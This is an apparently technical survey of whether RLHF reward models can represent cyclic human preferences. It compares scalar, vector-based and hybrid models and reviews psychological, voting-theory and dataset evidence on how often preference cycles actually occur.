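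Normalizing has a mixed practical effect. Zhang and colleagues write that it consistently improved models with prompt-dependent weights. On RewardBench, it raised the scores of these models by 0.6 to 1.6 points at all four vector sizes they tried with 8 billion parameters, but lowered them at three of the four sizes with 2 billion parameters.

### What one plane rules out

In one plane, no answer can beat all three members of a cycle. If A, B and C form a cycle, the steps from A to B, B to C and C back to A are each less than half a turn and add up to a full turn. If D beat all three, their arrows would all lie within the half turn counterclockwise from D. That would leave a gap of more than half a turn between two of the arrows, so one of the steps would be too large.

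For example, let A, B and C be the three unit vectors above and put D at 330 degrees. D scores 0.5 against A, 0.5 against B and −1 against C, so it beats A and B with probability 62% each and loses to C with probability 73%. Turning D raises its score against some answers and lowers it against others, because the three scores always add up to zero. Lengthening D can't turn a loss into a win, because length changes the size of a score but not its sign. For the same reason, normalizing the vectors doesn't change which majorities a model can represent.

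This limit could matter in practice. A prompt might have one correct answer and three incorrect ones with different kinds of mistakes, so that people's preferences among the incorrect ones form a cycle. A model with a single plane would get the majority preference wrong for at least one of the six pairs of answers.

Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021), in *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, prove that this is essentially the only obstacle in one plane. Reversing an answer's arrow turns all its wins into losses, so no answer can lose to a whole cycle either. Any table of majorities without ties that avoids both patterns fits. The vectors can be found by picking one answer and reversing the results between the answers it beats and all the rest, including the picked answer itself. The paper shows that the new table is always a plain ranking, which fits on a horizontal line. Reversing the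 arrows of the answers in the first group then restores the original results.

They also examined 114 real tables of majorities, covering elections, sushi, cars and other subjects, with 5 to 23 options each. Of these, 76 fit in one plane. Plain rankings also fit in one plane, so this figure does not show how many tables contained a cycle.

Two planes are enough for a cycle and an answer that beats all of it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* gives a construction, which looks like this for three answers:

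| Answer | First plane | Second plane |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (−0.50, 0.87) | (1, 0) |
| C | (−0.50, −0.87) | (1, 0) |
| D | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

The first plane contains the cycle, and D scores zero against A, B and C there. In the second plane, A, B and C are identical, so they score zero against each other. D scores 1 against each of them in that plane, so it beats each with probability 73%.

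Rajkumar and colleagues prove that a model with four dimensions can't represent one pattern among twelve answers. In this pattern, eleven answers each beat five of the other ten, exactly two answers lose to both members of any pair of the eleven, and the twelfth answer beats all eleven. They suspect, but have not proved, that four dimensions also can't represent a similar pattern among eight answers. Representing every possible pattern among n answers requires a number of dimensions that grows at least in proportion to the square root of n.

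Some tables may need far fewer dimensions. One can start with a plain ranking, which takes two, and add two more for each answer that beats one ranked above it, so a table with few such answers needs few dimensions. All these results concern only which answer wins each comparison. Matching the exact probabilities can take as many dimensions as there are answers.

### Adding a scalar reward

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes a different remedy, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which adds a scalar reward to the vectors:

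$$s(A,B) = \big(r(A) - r(B)\big) + s_{\text{vectors}}(A,B)$$

A single language model computes both parts from the same reading of an answer. The vectors have length 1, which limits the size of their score, and the reward stays within a fixed range.

Suppose A, B and C have the three unit vectors 120 degrees apart and rewards of 0, and λ is 1. The vectors then contribute at most 1 to any comparison. If D has a reward of 2, it scores at least 2 − 1 = 1 against each of them, whichever way its vector points, and wins with probability 73% or more. A, B and C still form a cycle because their rewards are equal.

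The hybrid is equivalent to a General Preference Model with two extra dimensions, because its scalar part acts as one more plane with the coordinates (r, 1). It therefore can't represent anything that longer vectors couldn't. Its advantage is that each answer gets a separate score for the overall ranking, so training doesn't have to find an arrangement of vectors that produces one.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also claims that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is a cycle to which the General Preference Model can't add an answer that beats every member. But its proof only covers the case where the cycle's members sit at the same angles in every plane. The same cycle also fits in one plane with longer vectors, which leaves a second plane free for the winner, as in the table above. The results of Rajkumar and colleagues are better evidence that any fixed number of dimensions eventually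 becomes insufficient. This limit also applies to the hybrid, whose vectors may have too few dimensions to represent a complicated cycle.

The vector part of a hybrid model may carry some of the ranking as well as the cycles, as the paper acknowledges. It would capture only cycles if the vectors averaged to zero, because each answer's gains and losses in that part would then cancel. In a trained hybrid, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51), which has a length of 0.53. Some answers therefore gain up to 0.53 on average from the vector part before weighting, on a scale where a single comparison can contribute at most 1. So the size of the vector part in a trained model doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

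### Tests on constructed cycles

To test whether a trained model can learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings of each answer for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three answers that form a cycle when each pair is judged by a different criterion.

| Answer | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total |
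|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

Preferences among three answers form a cycle when A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness. Four datasets of such cycles, with 216 to 363 examples each, were used to train a scalar model and a General Preference Model from the same 2-billion-parameter language model.

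| Criteria in the cycle | Scalar model | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

A scalar model can get at most 67% accuracy on a cycle of three answers, because a ranking can agree with only two of the three links. Three of the four results come close to this ceiling, though Zhang and colleagues compare the scalar model to random guessing instead. Training doesn't push the model toward the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues explain in their conference slides that the best Bradley-Terry fit to rock, paper, scissors gives all three the same reward, so the accuracy depends on small accidental differences between rewards.

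The perfect scores confirm that a network reading one answer at a time can learn vectors that form cycles. They are weaker evidence that it would recognize a cycle in new material, because the models trained for 50 passes over a few hundred examples and the test used different pairs from the same dataset.

The scores also aren't evidence that people have cyclic preferences, because the cycles come from switching the criterion between pairs. A judge who adds up the four ratings in the example gets no cycle, ranking C first, A second and B third. B beats C on truthfulness but loses on the other three. Zhang and colleagues argue that the cycle could arise without a change of criteria, but their explanation relies on some evaluators preferring B to C while others prefer C to A. They offer this as an interpretation of the ratings and did not collect votes on the three pairs.

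*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* repeated the experiment with a fourth answer that beats the other three on every criterion used. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, as the models learned that the fourth answer wins its three comparisons, and then toward 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid reached 75% sooner than a General Preference Model with four dimensions and ended with higher accuracy. A General Preference Model with two dimensions did not learn the cycle, as expected from the half-plane argument.

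Neither team included a joint pairwise model in these tests. A joint model's design lets it represent cycles, but the experiments don't show how easily it would learn them from a few hundred examples.

### Gains on benchmarks without cycles

On ordinary preference data, the advantage of vectors is smaller and harder to interpret. Both teams trained their models on about 80,000 public comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on RewardBench. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* mainly used RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four answers.

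| Model | RewardBench, 2B | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench 2, 2B | RewardBench 2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 74.9% | 90.6% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, 2 dimensions | 80.3% | 91.4% | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, 4 dimensions | 80.4% | 91.6% | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| General Preference Model, best of 6 or 8 dimensions | 82.3% | 91.9% | – | – |
| Hybrid, 2 dimensions and a scalar | – | – | 57.6% | 71.0% |
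| Hybrid, 4 dimensions and a scalar | – | – | 57.1% | 70.7% |

On RewardBench, the General Preference Model beats the scalar model by at most 7.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 1.3 points at 8 billion. On RewardBench 2, the hybrid beats the best other model by at most 1.23 points at the smaller size and 0.85 at the larger.

Both benchmarks test only whether a model separates better answers from worse ones, which scalar rewards can do perfectly, so these gains don't show that the benchmarks contain cycles. Any advantage must come from easier learning, better use of the prompt or some other difference in training.

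One such difference, the scaling of scores in the loss, may explain part of the 7.4 points. Zhang and colleagues divided the General Preference Model's scores by 0.1, which makes each training step respond more strongly to errors, but they list no such factor for the scalar model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* used the same factor for every model. There, the General Preference Model was at best half a point ahead of the scalar model at 2 billion parameters and slightly behind it at 8 billion. The two papers also used different benchmarks, so comparing their results doesn't establish the cause.

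The gain at 8 billion parameters is also small compared with the effect of design details. Zhang and colleagues tried sixteen versions of the larger model, varying the number of dimensions, the normalization and the weights. The versions' average scores ranged from 90.2% to 91.9%, and three scored below the scalar model.

Similar caution applies to the hybrid's results. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* highlights its lead on the Ties part of RewardBench 2, where several answers are equally correct. Scores there differ by multiples of 0.98 points, which is consistent with a set of 102 questions, so the hybrid's lead over its closest rival at each size amounts to one question. Removing the prompt-dependent weights, the limit on the reward or the normalization changed the hybrid's overall average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points, about as much as its lead over the other models.

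Human votes have given vectors even less of an advantage, as *Similar Models, Broken Odds* found for entire chatbots.

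## Why might human preferences form cycles?

The ability to represent cycles is useful only if people's preferences contain them. One person's choices might form a cycle because of how that person compares the options, though psychologists have argued about such cycles for more than fifty years. A group's majority preferences might also form a cycle, which is easier to explain because it requires only that the members disagree.

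### Small differences that add up

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to show that individuals can have predictable cycles. The main experiment used five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

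Tversky printed the prizes as numbers but showed each chance as the shaded part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He picked eight students from 18 volunteers because an earlier session suggested that their choices might be cyclic. Each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with unrelated choices in between.

Suppose someone chooses the gamble with the larger prize unless the chances of winning differ by at least 4/24, in which case they choose the gamble with the better chance. Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. This person chooses A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, because the chances of winning in neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24. But the chances in A and E differ by 4/24, so the person chooses E over A, which completes the cycle.

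The same thing could happen with five drafts of a report, each a little shorter and slightly less complete than the one before. An annotator who ignores small omissions would prefer the shorter of any two neighbouring drafts, yet might prefer the first draft to the last. Such a series may be rare among the answers that annotators compare. Tversky designed the gambles to produce a cycle and chose people who seemed prone to one, so we can't infer from his experiment how common these cycles are.

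### A person who varies between rankings

Tversky treated a person as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that this can make consistent people look inconsistent. In their example, an adviser meets a student three times a week, always at whichever of two places is closer to that day's classroom. From nearest to farthest, the order is alumni center, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni center on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni center, library on Fridays.

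Over the term, the adviser chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, although the adviser has a clear ranking every day.

A person who varies between rankings can't produce every pattern, however. Whenever their current ranking has A above B and B above C, it must also have A above C. If A is above B 90% of the time and B is above C 90% of the time, both are true at least 80% of the time, so the person must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general,

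$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1$$

A second adviser in the example chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time. The majority preferences don't form a cycle, but no mixture of rankings can produce these percentages.

The inequality also limits how strong a cycle can be. If all three majorities have the same size p, the inequality becomes p + p − (1 − p) ≤ 1, so p can't exceed 2/3. The earlier cycle based on accuracy, clarity and brevity had majorities of 73%, 73% and 78%, which are too large for a mixture of rankings. The 70% cycle that the General Preference Model produces from three evenly spaced vectors is also too strong. Models that allow cycles can therefore represent some cycles that no person whose preferences are a mixture of rankings could have.

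For up to five options, any table that satisfies the inequality for every triple could come from a mixture of rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues used this to test 107 sets of choices, each pooled across the participants in a study. Twelve sets broke the inequality, but only four violations were statistically significant, compared with about five expected by chance at the 5% level. They are cautious about these pooled results because some studies let people revise earlier choices, but they draw the same conclusion from human and animal studies more broadly, including a reanalysis of Tversky's data. They also cite a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, in which only one of Tversky's reported violations remained significant.

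### Later tests

Passing this test doesn't prove that a person's preferences are transitive. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and has the opposite preferences on the other half. Overall, this person chooses each option in every pair 50% of the time, so the percentages pass the test even though the choices form a cycle every day. To detect this, researchers have to examine together the choices a person makes in one session. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts the approach of Regenwetter and colleagues, which assumes that people draw a ranking at random for each choice, with an alternative analysis.

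Attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have had mixed results. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) did not reproduce the cyclic pattern in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*. Birnbaum (2010) tested Tversky's explanation in three new ways and found few people whose choices fitted any version of it.

Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, come closer to Tversky's view. They reviewed six replications and fitted a model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time and then combine the differences. Depending on its settings, the model predicts either a ranking or a cycle. It fitted most individuals very well, and many of them violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicted. The debate has since moved on to what causes these violations. Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024), in *Violations of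 transitive preference*, compare explanations that allow a strength on one attribute to make up for a weakness on another with explanations that don't.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ranyard and Taylor report that some people's majority choices violate transitivity, and Regenwetter and colleagues accept that this can happen when a person varies between rankings.

A scalar reward model can't represent a cycle in the majorities, whatever its cause, but the cause affects what developers can do about it. If the prompt said where the adviser was teaching, a scalar model could give each meeting place a different reward on each day and predict every choice. Adding context wouldn't help with someone who ignores small differences, because that person's choices form a cycle even when the context stays the same.

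### Disagreement within a group

The adviser's three weekdays could equally be three annotators. In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out that people with consistent rankings can produce a cycle when they vote. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three people score three answers:

| Annotator | Ranking | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 9 | 8 | 7 |
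| 2 | B, C, A | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, so the probability that a random annotator agrees with it is 2/3.

Every answer has an average score of 5, so averaging the scores gives a tie rather than a cycle. Pairwise votes don't record how strongly people feel, so if annotator 1 gave A a score of 90 instead of 9, A would have by far the highest average but the votes would stay the same.

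Munos and colleagues use the same numbers to show that preferences between chatbots can form a cycle even when everyone agrees on the quality of every answer. Suppose one chatbot writes answers of quality 2, 4 or 9, a second writes answers of quality 1, 6 or 8, and a third writes answers of quality 3, 5 or 7, with each value equally likely. If the better answer always wins, the first chatbot beats the second in five of the nine possible match-ups. The second beats the third and the third beats the first equally often, so a cycle among chatbots is not evidence of a cycle among answers.

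Condorcet's example needs a fairly even split between three rankings. Liu and colleagues checked how often cycles arise when the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers are chosen at random. About 6% of the populations they generated had a cycle.

Two groups are enough to produce a cycle if choices within each group vary. Suppose 40% of people follow a Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other 60% follow one with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

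| Comparison | Smaller group (40%) | Larger group (60%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | 27% | 51% |
| B over C | 88% | 27% | 51% |
| C over A | 2% | 88% | 54% |

The smaller group has stronger preferences, so it decides the comparisons between A and B and between B and C. When people compare A with C, both groups are close to unanimous, so the larger one wins. This creates a cycle, even though a scalar model could represent either group perfectly on its own. The majorities are slim, however. If everyone always chose their favorite, the larger group would win every comparison and there would be no cycle.

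### Are cycles almost certain with many answers?

Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. They suppose that at least three annotators each rank the same n answers, and that a majority decides each pair. The probability of at least one cycle is then

$$P(\text{cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

In the simplest case, all rankings are equally likely. Three annotators can rank three answers in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, 12 of which give a cycle, so the probability of a cycle is 1/18. The proof divides the n answers into separate groups of three and multiplies the probabilities that each group has no cycle. The probability of at least one cycle is therefore at least 44% for 30 answers and at least 90% for 120. The true probabilities are higher because the proof ignores most triples. For example, nine answers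 contain 84 triples, of which 4.7 form a cycle on average.

Equally likely rankings would mean that people have no shared sense of quality. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to what they call the Luce model, in which each answer has a fixed positive weight λ. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. For three answers, this gives

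$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+\lambda_C} \times \frac{\lambda_B}{\lambda_B+\lambda_C}$$

This has the same formula as the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings, although Liu and colleagues warn against confusing the two. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the Plackett-Luce model with the exponential of a reward in place of each weight, so an answer's reward is the logarithm of its weight.

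This means that the Luce model's pairwise probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Liu and colleagues show that drawing a ranking in this way is equivalent to running a race in which each answer has an independent random finishing time, and answers with larger weights tend to finish sooner. C's time has no effect on whether A finishes before B, so

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B} = \sigma(\log \lambda_A - \log \lambda_B)$$

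In an unlimited population of such annotators, a scalar model could predict every vote share exactly, and the majority preferences would not form a cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from small panels. If A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1, then 60% of the population prefers A to B, 67% prefers B to C and 75% prefers A to C. A random panel of three people from this population still has a 1 in 30 chance of producing a cycle.

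Larger panels match the population more closely, so for any fixed set of answers with different weights, cycles become rarer as the panel grows. The theorem is consistent with this because its constants depend on the size of the panel. Even with equal weights, the proof's lower bound on the probability of a cycle among three answers falls from 1 in 216 with three annotators to about 1 in 60 million with ten.

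That guarantee is only a lower limit, and the true probability doesn't fall to zero when the weights are equal. The population is then split 50–50 on every pair, so chance decides every majority, and even a very large panel produces a cycle among three answers about 9% of the time. The theorem also requires all the weights to stay within fixed limits, so as the number of answers grows, many of them must become nearly tied. Only a very large panel could rank those correctly.

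Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't accurately capture human preferences. That conclusion is reasonable if the panel contains everyone whose preferences matter, such as a committee of five doctors. But if the panel is a sample from a larger public that follows the Luce model, its cycles are noise. A joint pairwise model that reproduced those cycles would predict the next panel's votes less accurately than a scalar model with the right rewards. Cycles can persist in a large population only if there is something the Luce model leaves out, such as groups with different rewards.

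### When training still respects majorities

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works well in practice even though Bradley-Terry training can rank an answer below one that it beats. Their explanation is that developers usually collect only one label per pair. They prove that if exactly one annotator compares each pair of answers, an answer that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward. If the labels contain no cycle, the rewards also reproduce the whole ranking.

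In Xing's reversal example, a large margin put the wrong answer first. That can't happen with one label per pair, because every win counts the same. If the labels form a cycle of three, the three answers get equal rewards, as in rock, paper, scissors.

However, the theorem concerns the recorded labels, which may differ from the majority view. Liu and colleagues give an example with five annotators, two of whom rank the answers A, B, C and three of whom rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two. But everyone prefers A to B, so A has seven wins in total, C has six and B has two. Training on all the votes would therefore give A the highest reward.

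Now suppose a developer asks only one person about each pair, choosing at random from the five each time. A always beats B, and C has a 60% chance of winning each of its comparisons.

| Labels | Probability | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| C beats A and B | 36% | C has the highest reward |
| A beats C | 40% | A has the highest reward |
| C beats A but loses to B | 24% | All three rewards are equal |

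Training always produces a ranking that matches the labels, but that ranking puts the majority's favorite first in only 36% of cases. A reward model also learns from similar prompts, so with enough of them its ranking would probably approach the one produced by training on all the votes, which puts A first.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers who can collect several labels per pair take a majority vote on each pair and train on the results. They call this Copeland RLHF, after a voting rule that counts how many opponents each candidate beats. In the example, C beats two opponents, A beats one and B beats none, so C gets the highest reward.

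However, the method counts a 5–0 vote the same as a 3–2 vote, so the rewards no longer predict how many people prefer an answer. Ranking C first is also debatable, because three of the five annotators like it best but the other two rank it last, whereas nobody ranks A last. When the majorities form a cycle of three, the method again gives all three answers equal rewards.

### What a joint model learns from a mixed population

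A joint pairwise model trained on enough votes from Condorcet's three annotators would learn a probability of 2/3 for each majority preference. It would learn the same probabilities from the adviser, because the adviser's three daily rankings match the annotators'. So its output can't show whether several people disagree or one person changes their mind.

Pooled pairwise votes can't distinguish strong disagreement from indifference. If half the population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair is split 50–50, just as it would be if everyone chose at random. A developer might want to handle these cases differently, for example by offering several answers when opinion is divided. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise votes alone can't identify the types of annotator in a mixed population, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.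 In this example, rankings would distinguish the two cases, because the divided population would produce only two of the six possible orders. Recording who cast each vote would also help.

Researchers can try to recover the groups from pairwise votes if they assume more about how each group chooses. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, do this for language models' own choices. These choices matter here because developers also use language models to label preference data. Seven open-weight models chose repeatedly between pairs of items in four tasks. They compared the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes and the funniness of jokes, and in the Moral Machine task they chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. In that task, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive,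 the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model switches between several consistent rankings. In their formula, ranking k has its own rewards and applies to a share πₖ of the comparisons. With probability αₖ, the model ignores the rewards and picks at random:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma\big(r_k(A)-r_k(B)\big)\right]$$

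The cycle with groups of 40% and 60% is an example of this formula with two rankings and no random picks.

Chawla and colleagues tested for violations of strong stochastic transitivity to check whether one ranking would be enough to explain the choices. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than one set of scores with independent noise could explain, even when the wording of the prompt and the order of the options were fixed. They take this to mean that no single ranking can explain the choices. But choices based on a single ranking can also violate strong stochastic transitivity if some comparisons are more decisive than others, as the votes on related chatbots did. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from correlated errors.

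As further evidence, the mixture predicted pairs left out of training at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases. It improved predictions most on the Moral Machine and the half-lives, and made little or no difference on jokes and cities.

Several rankings don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. They can also reflect what Chawla and colleagues call structured confusion. For city populations, which have correct answers, their method estimated that DeepSeek-R1 14B used about three rankings. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but two of the rankings put it third and the dominant one put it 41st. High estimates of the number of rankings are also uncertain. On simulated data, the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five. Its estimate for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the Moral Machine was 4.9, close to the maximum of five that it allowed.

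They also applied the method to human votes from the Moral Machine and found three rankings. The largest, which covered 59% of the comparisons, favored children and pregnant women. The second covered 26% and favored doctors, executives and other high-status people over children and pregnant women. A third ranking covered the remaining 15%. These are shares of comparisons, not people, because the method doesn't use information about who cast each vote. The 26% could come from a quarter of the voters, or from most voters taking that view about a quarter of the time.

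## How often do human preferences over answers form cycles?

A dataset can contain a cycle only if it has at least three answers to the same prompt and a separate judgment on each pair. Few preference datasets have both, so most would contain no cycles even if cyclic preferences were common.

### What preference datasets can record

In Chatbot Arena, a user reads two answers to a prompt and votes once. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human comparisons, also has two answers per prompt, but three to five people judge them. The human labels for AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, are similar; *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes about 650 questions with two answers each and four annotators.

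When a prompt has only two answers, a scalar reward model can represent people's preferences between them with a single reward gap. It fits one label by giving the chosen answer the higher reward, and it matches a three-to-one split among four annotators with a gap of 1.10. If the model predicts such data badly, the cause is something other than its restriction to scalar rewards.

Rankings also hide cycles, because an annotator who puts several answers in order can't record a cycle among them. This applies to InstructGPT's data and to *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), in which experts ranked three research reports. If several people rank the same answers, the majority preferences can still form a cycle, as in Condorcet's example, but the data can't show whether any one person has cyclic preferences.

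*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to 300,000 questions. Well over 90% of the pairs come from SHP-2, a collection of comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange. SHP-2 counts one comment as preferred to another if it appeared later and still has a higher score. The scores put all the comments on a question in order, so these labels can't form a cycle. Jahan and colleagues report how often language models' judgments form cycles, but give no rate for people.

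No one seems to have published a reliable rate of cycles in human preferences over chatbot answers, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes cyclic patterns as often present in human feedback, but neither of the studies it cites measured how often they occur among chatbot answers. Tversky studied choices between gambles, using students selected because they seemed prone to cycles, and Munos and colleagues constructed an example with three imaginary annotators.

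Two datasets come closer to what is needed. MT-Bench has human judgments on 80 questions with six answers each. Tripathi and colleagues count 1,689 judgments for the first turn of these conversations, which is an average of only 1.4 for each of the 15 pairs of answers to a question. Cycles can appear in this data, but a single careless vote can create one.

For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people each judged the same 120 pairs of answers. The researchers arranged six answers to each of 20 prompts in a circle and paired each answer with its two neighbours. This covers six of the 15 possible pairs for each prompt. No three answers were all compared with each other, so the only cycle that can appear runs through all six. Coin flips would produce such a cycle for 1 prompt in 32 on average.

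### How many cycles chance produces

Even when a dataset can record cycles, many of them may come from inconsistent judgments. Suppose a judge has a fixed order, with A best and C worst, and picks the better answer in each pair with probability p. The three comparisons can form a cycle in two ways:

- The judge is right about A over B and B over C but picks C over A. This has probability p × p × (1−p).
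- The judge is wrong about those two pairs but correctly picks A over C. This has probability (1−p) × (1−p) × p.

Adding them gives

$$P(\text{cycle}) = p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

A judge who is right 70% of the time therefore produces a cycle in 21% of triples, even though the judge's underlying preferences contain none. The last column of the table instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which A and C are easier to compare than the other two pairs.

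| Accuracy on A against B and on B against C | Cycles if A against C is equally hard | Cycles under the Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin flips) | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 24% | 22% |
| 70% | 21% | 15% |
| 80% | 16% | 8% |
| 90% | 9% | 2% |

A fairly careful judge with a fixed order could therefore produce a raw cycle rate of 10%. The columns also differ by a factor of more than four at 90%, so the number of cycles expected from chance depends heavily on how much easier the wide gaps are to judge.

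Cycles that occur more often in one direction than the other are evidence against additivity, but they don't prove that preferences are cyclic. A judge who has a fixed order over three answers and judges each pair correctly 70% of the time produces a cycle in one direction 14.7% of the time and in the other 6.3% of the time, because the first requires one mistake and the second requires two.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases. Preferences that people had first called slight were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones.

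This figure gives a rough estimate of the cycles to expect from noise. Someone who picks the better answer with probability p makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1−p)², which equals 1 − 2p(1−p). So

$$P(\text{cycle}) = p(1-p) = \frac{1 - \text{agreement on repeat}}{2} = \frac{1-0.68}{2} = 16\%$$

This corresponds to an accuracy of 80%. With only 75 comparisons, the agreement could easily be between 57% and 79%, which would give cycles in 11% to 21% of triples. The estimate also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. For the Bradley-Terry judge in the 70% row, this assumption would give 18% instead of the correct 15%. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch to or from that answer probably counted as a change. Still, if a study asked such people about each pair once and found cycles in 15% of triples, that would not be evidence of cyclic preferences.

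*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes measuring an annotator's self-consistency by counting their cycles, which avoids showing them the same pairs twice. This works if every cycle is a mistake. The paper mentions an exception, in which an annotator prefers sentence A to B and B to C for their grammar, but C to A for its fluency.

### Cyclic information in Chatbot Arena votes

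Chatbot Arena has too few answers per prompt to show cycles among answers, but each chatbot faces many others. Xing used this to test whether one score per chatbot could explain the votes. Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 chatbots, dropped the ties (31% of the votes), and kept pairs of chatbots with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group had 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the log-odds for these 74 pairs depend on only 31 free numbers, so they must satisfy 43 independent loop equations.

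The cyclic share was 4.2%. Noise would produce some of this even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right. An average pair has about 200 votes, which leaves its log-odds uncertain by about 0.14, and these errors don't cancel around a loop. To estimate how much of the share noise would produce, Xing fitted Bradley-Terry scores and used them to simulate the votes 2,000 times, keeping the real number of votes for each pair. The simulated cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and only 0.8% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

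The misfit is small, however. A likelihood-ratio test compares the Bradley-Terry model with one that matches every pair exactly. Its statistic, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood, was 70.6. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, it would average about 43, or one for each loop equation. Subtracting that amount and dividing by twice the number of votes gives

$$\frac{70.6 - 43}{2 \times 15{,}001} \approx 0.00092 \text{ nats} \approx 0.0013 \text{ bits per comparison}$$

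The figure is 0.0034 bits without the correction for noise. The earlier formula for information loss converts 0.00092 nats to a typical error of about 0.09 in the log-odds, or two percentage points when a comparison is close.

The result holds when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It is weaker when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06), and it loses significance if the analysis then includes pairs with fewer votes. Xing suggests that ties add many uninformative labels, which dilute the pattern. Coding prompts had the largest excess, with a cyclic share of 8.1% against 4.5% expected from noise, and math prompts had no excess. But splitting the votes by topic leaves too few votes in each for a reliable test, and the coding result is not significant (p = 0.088).

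Xing points out that the votes come from many prompts and many people, and pooling them can produce a cyclic part even if a scalar reward model could predict the votes on each prompt. The platform also chose which chatbots to pair, and the 74 pairs are only 15% of the possible ones.

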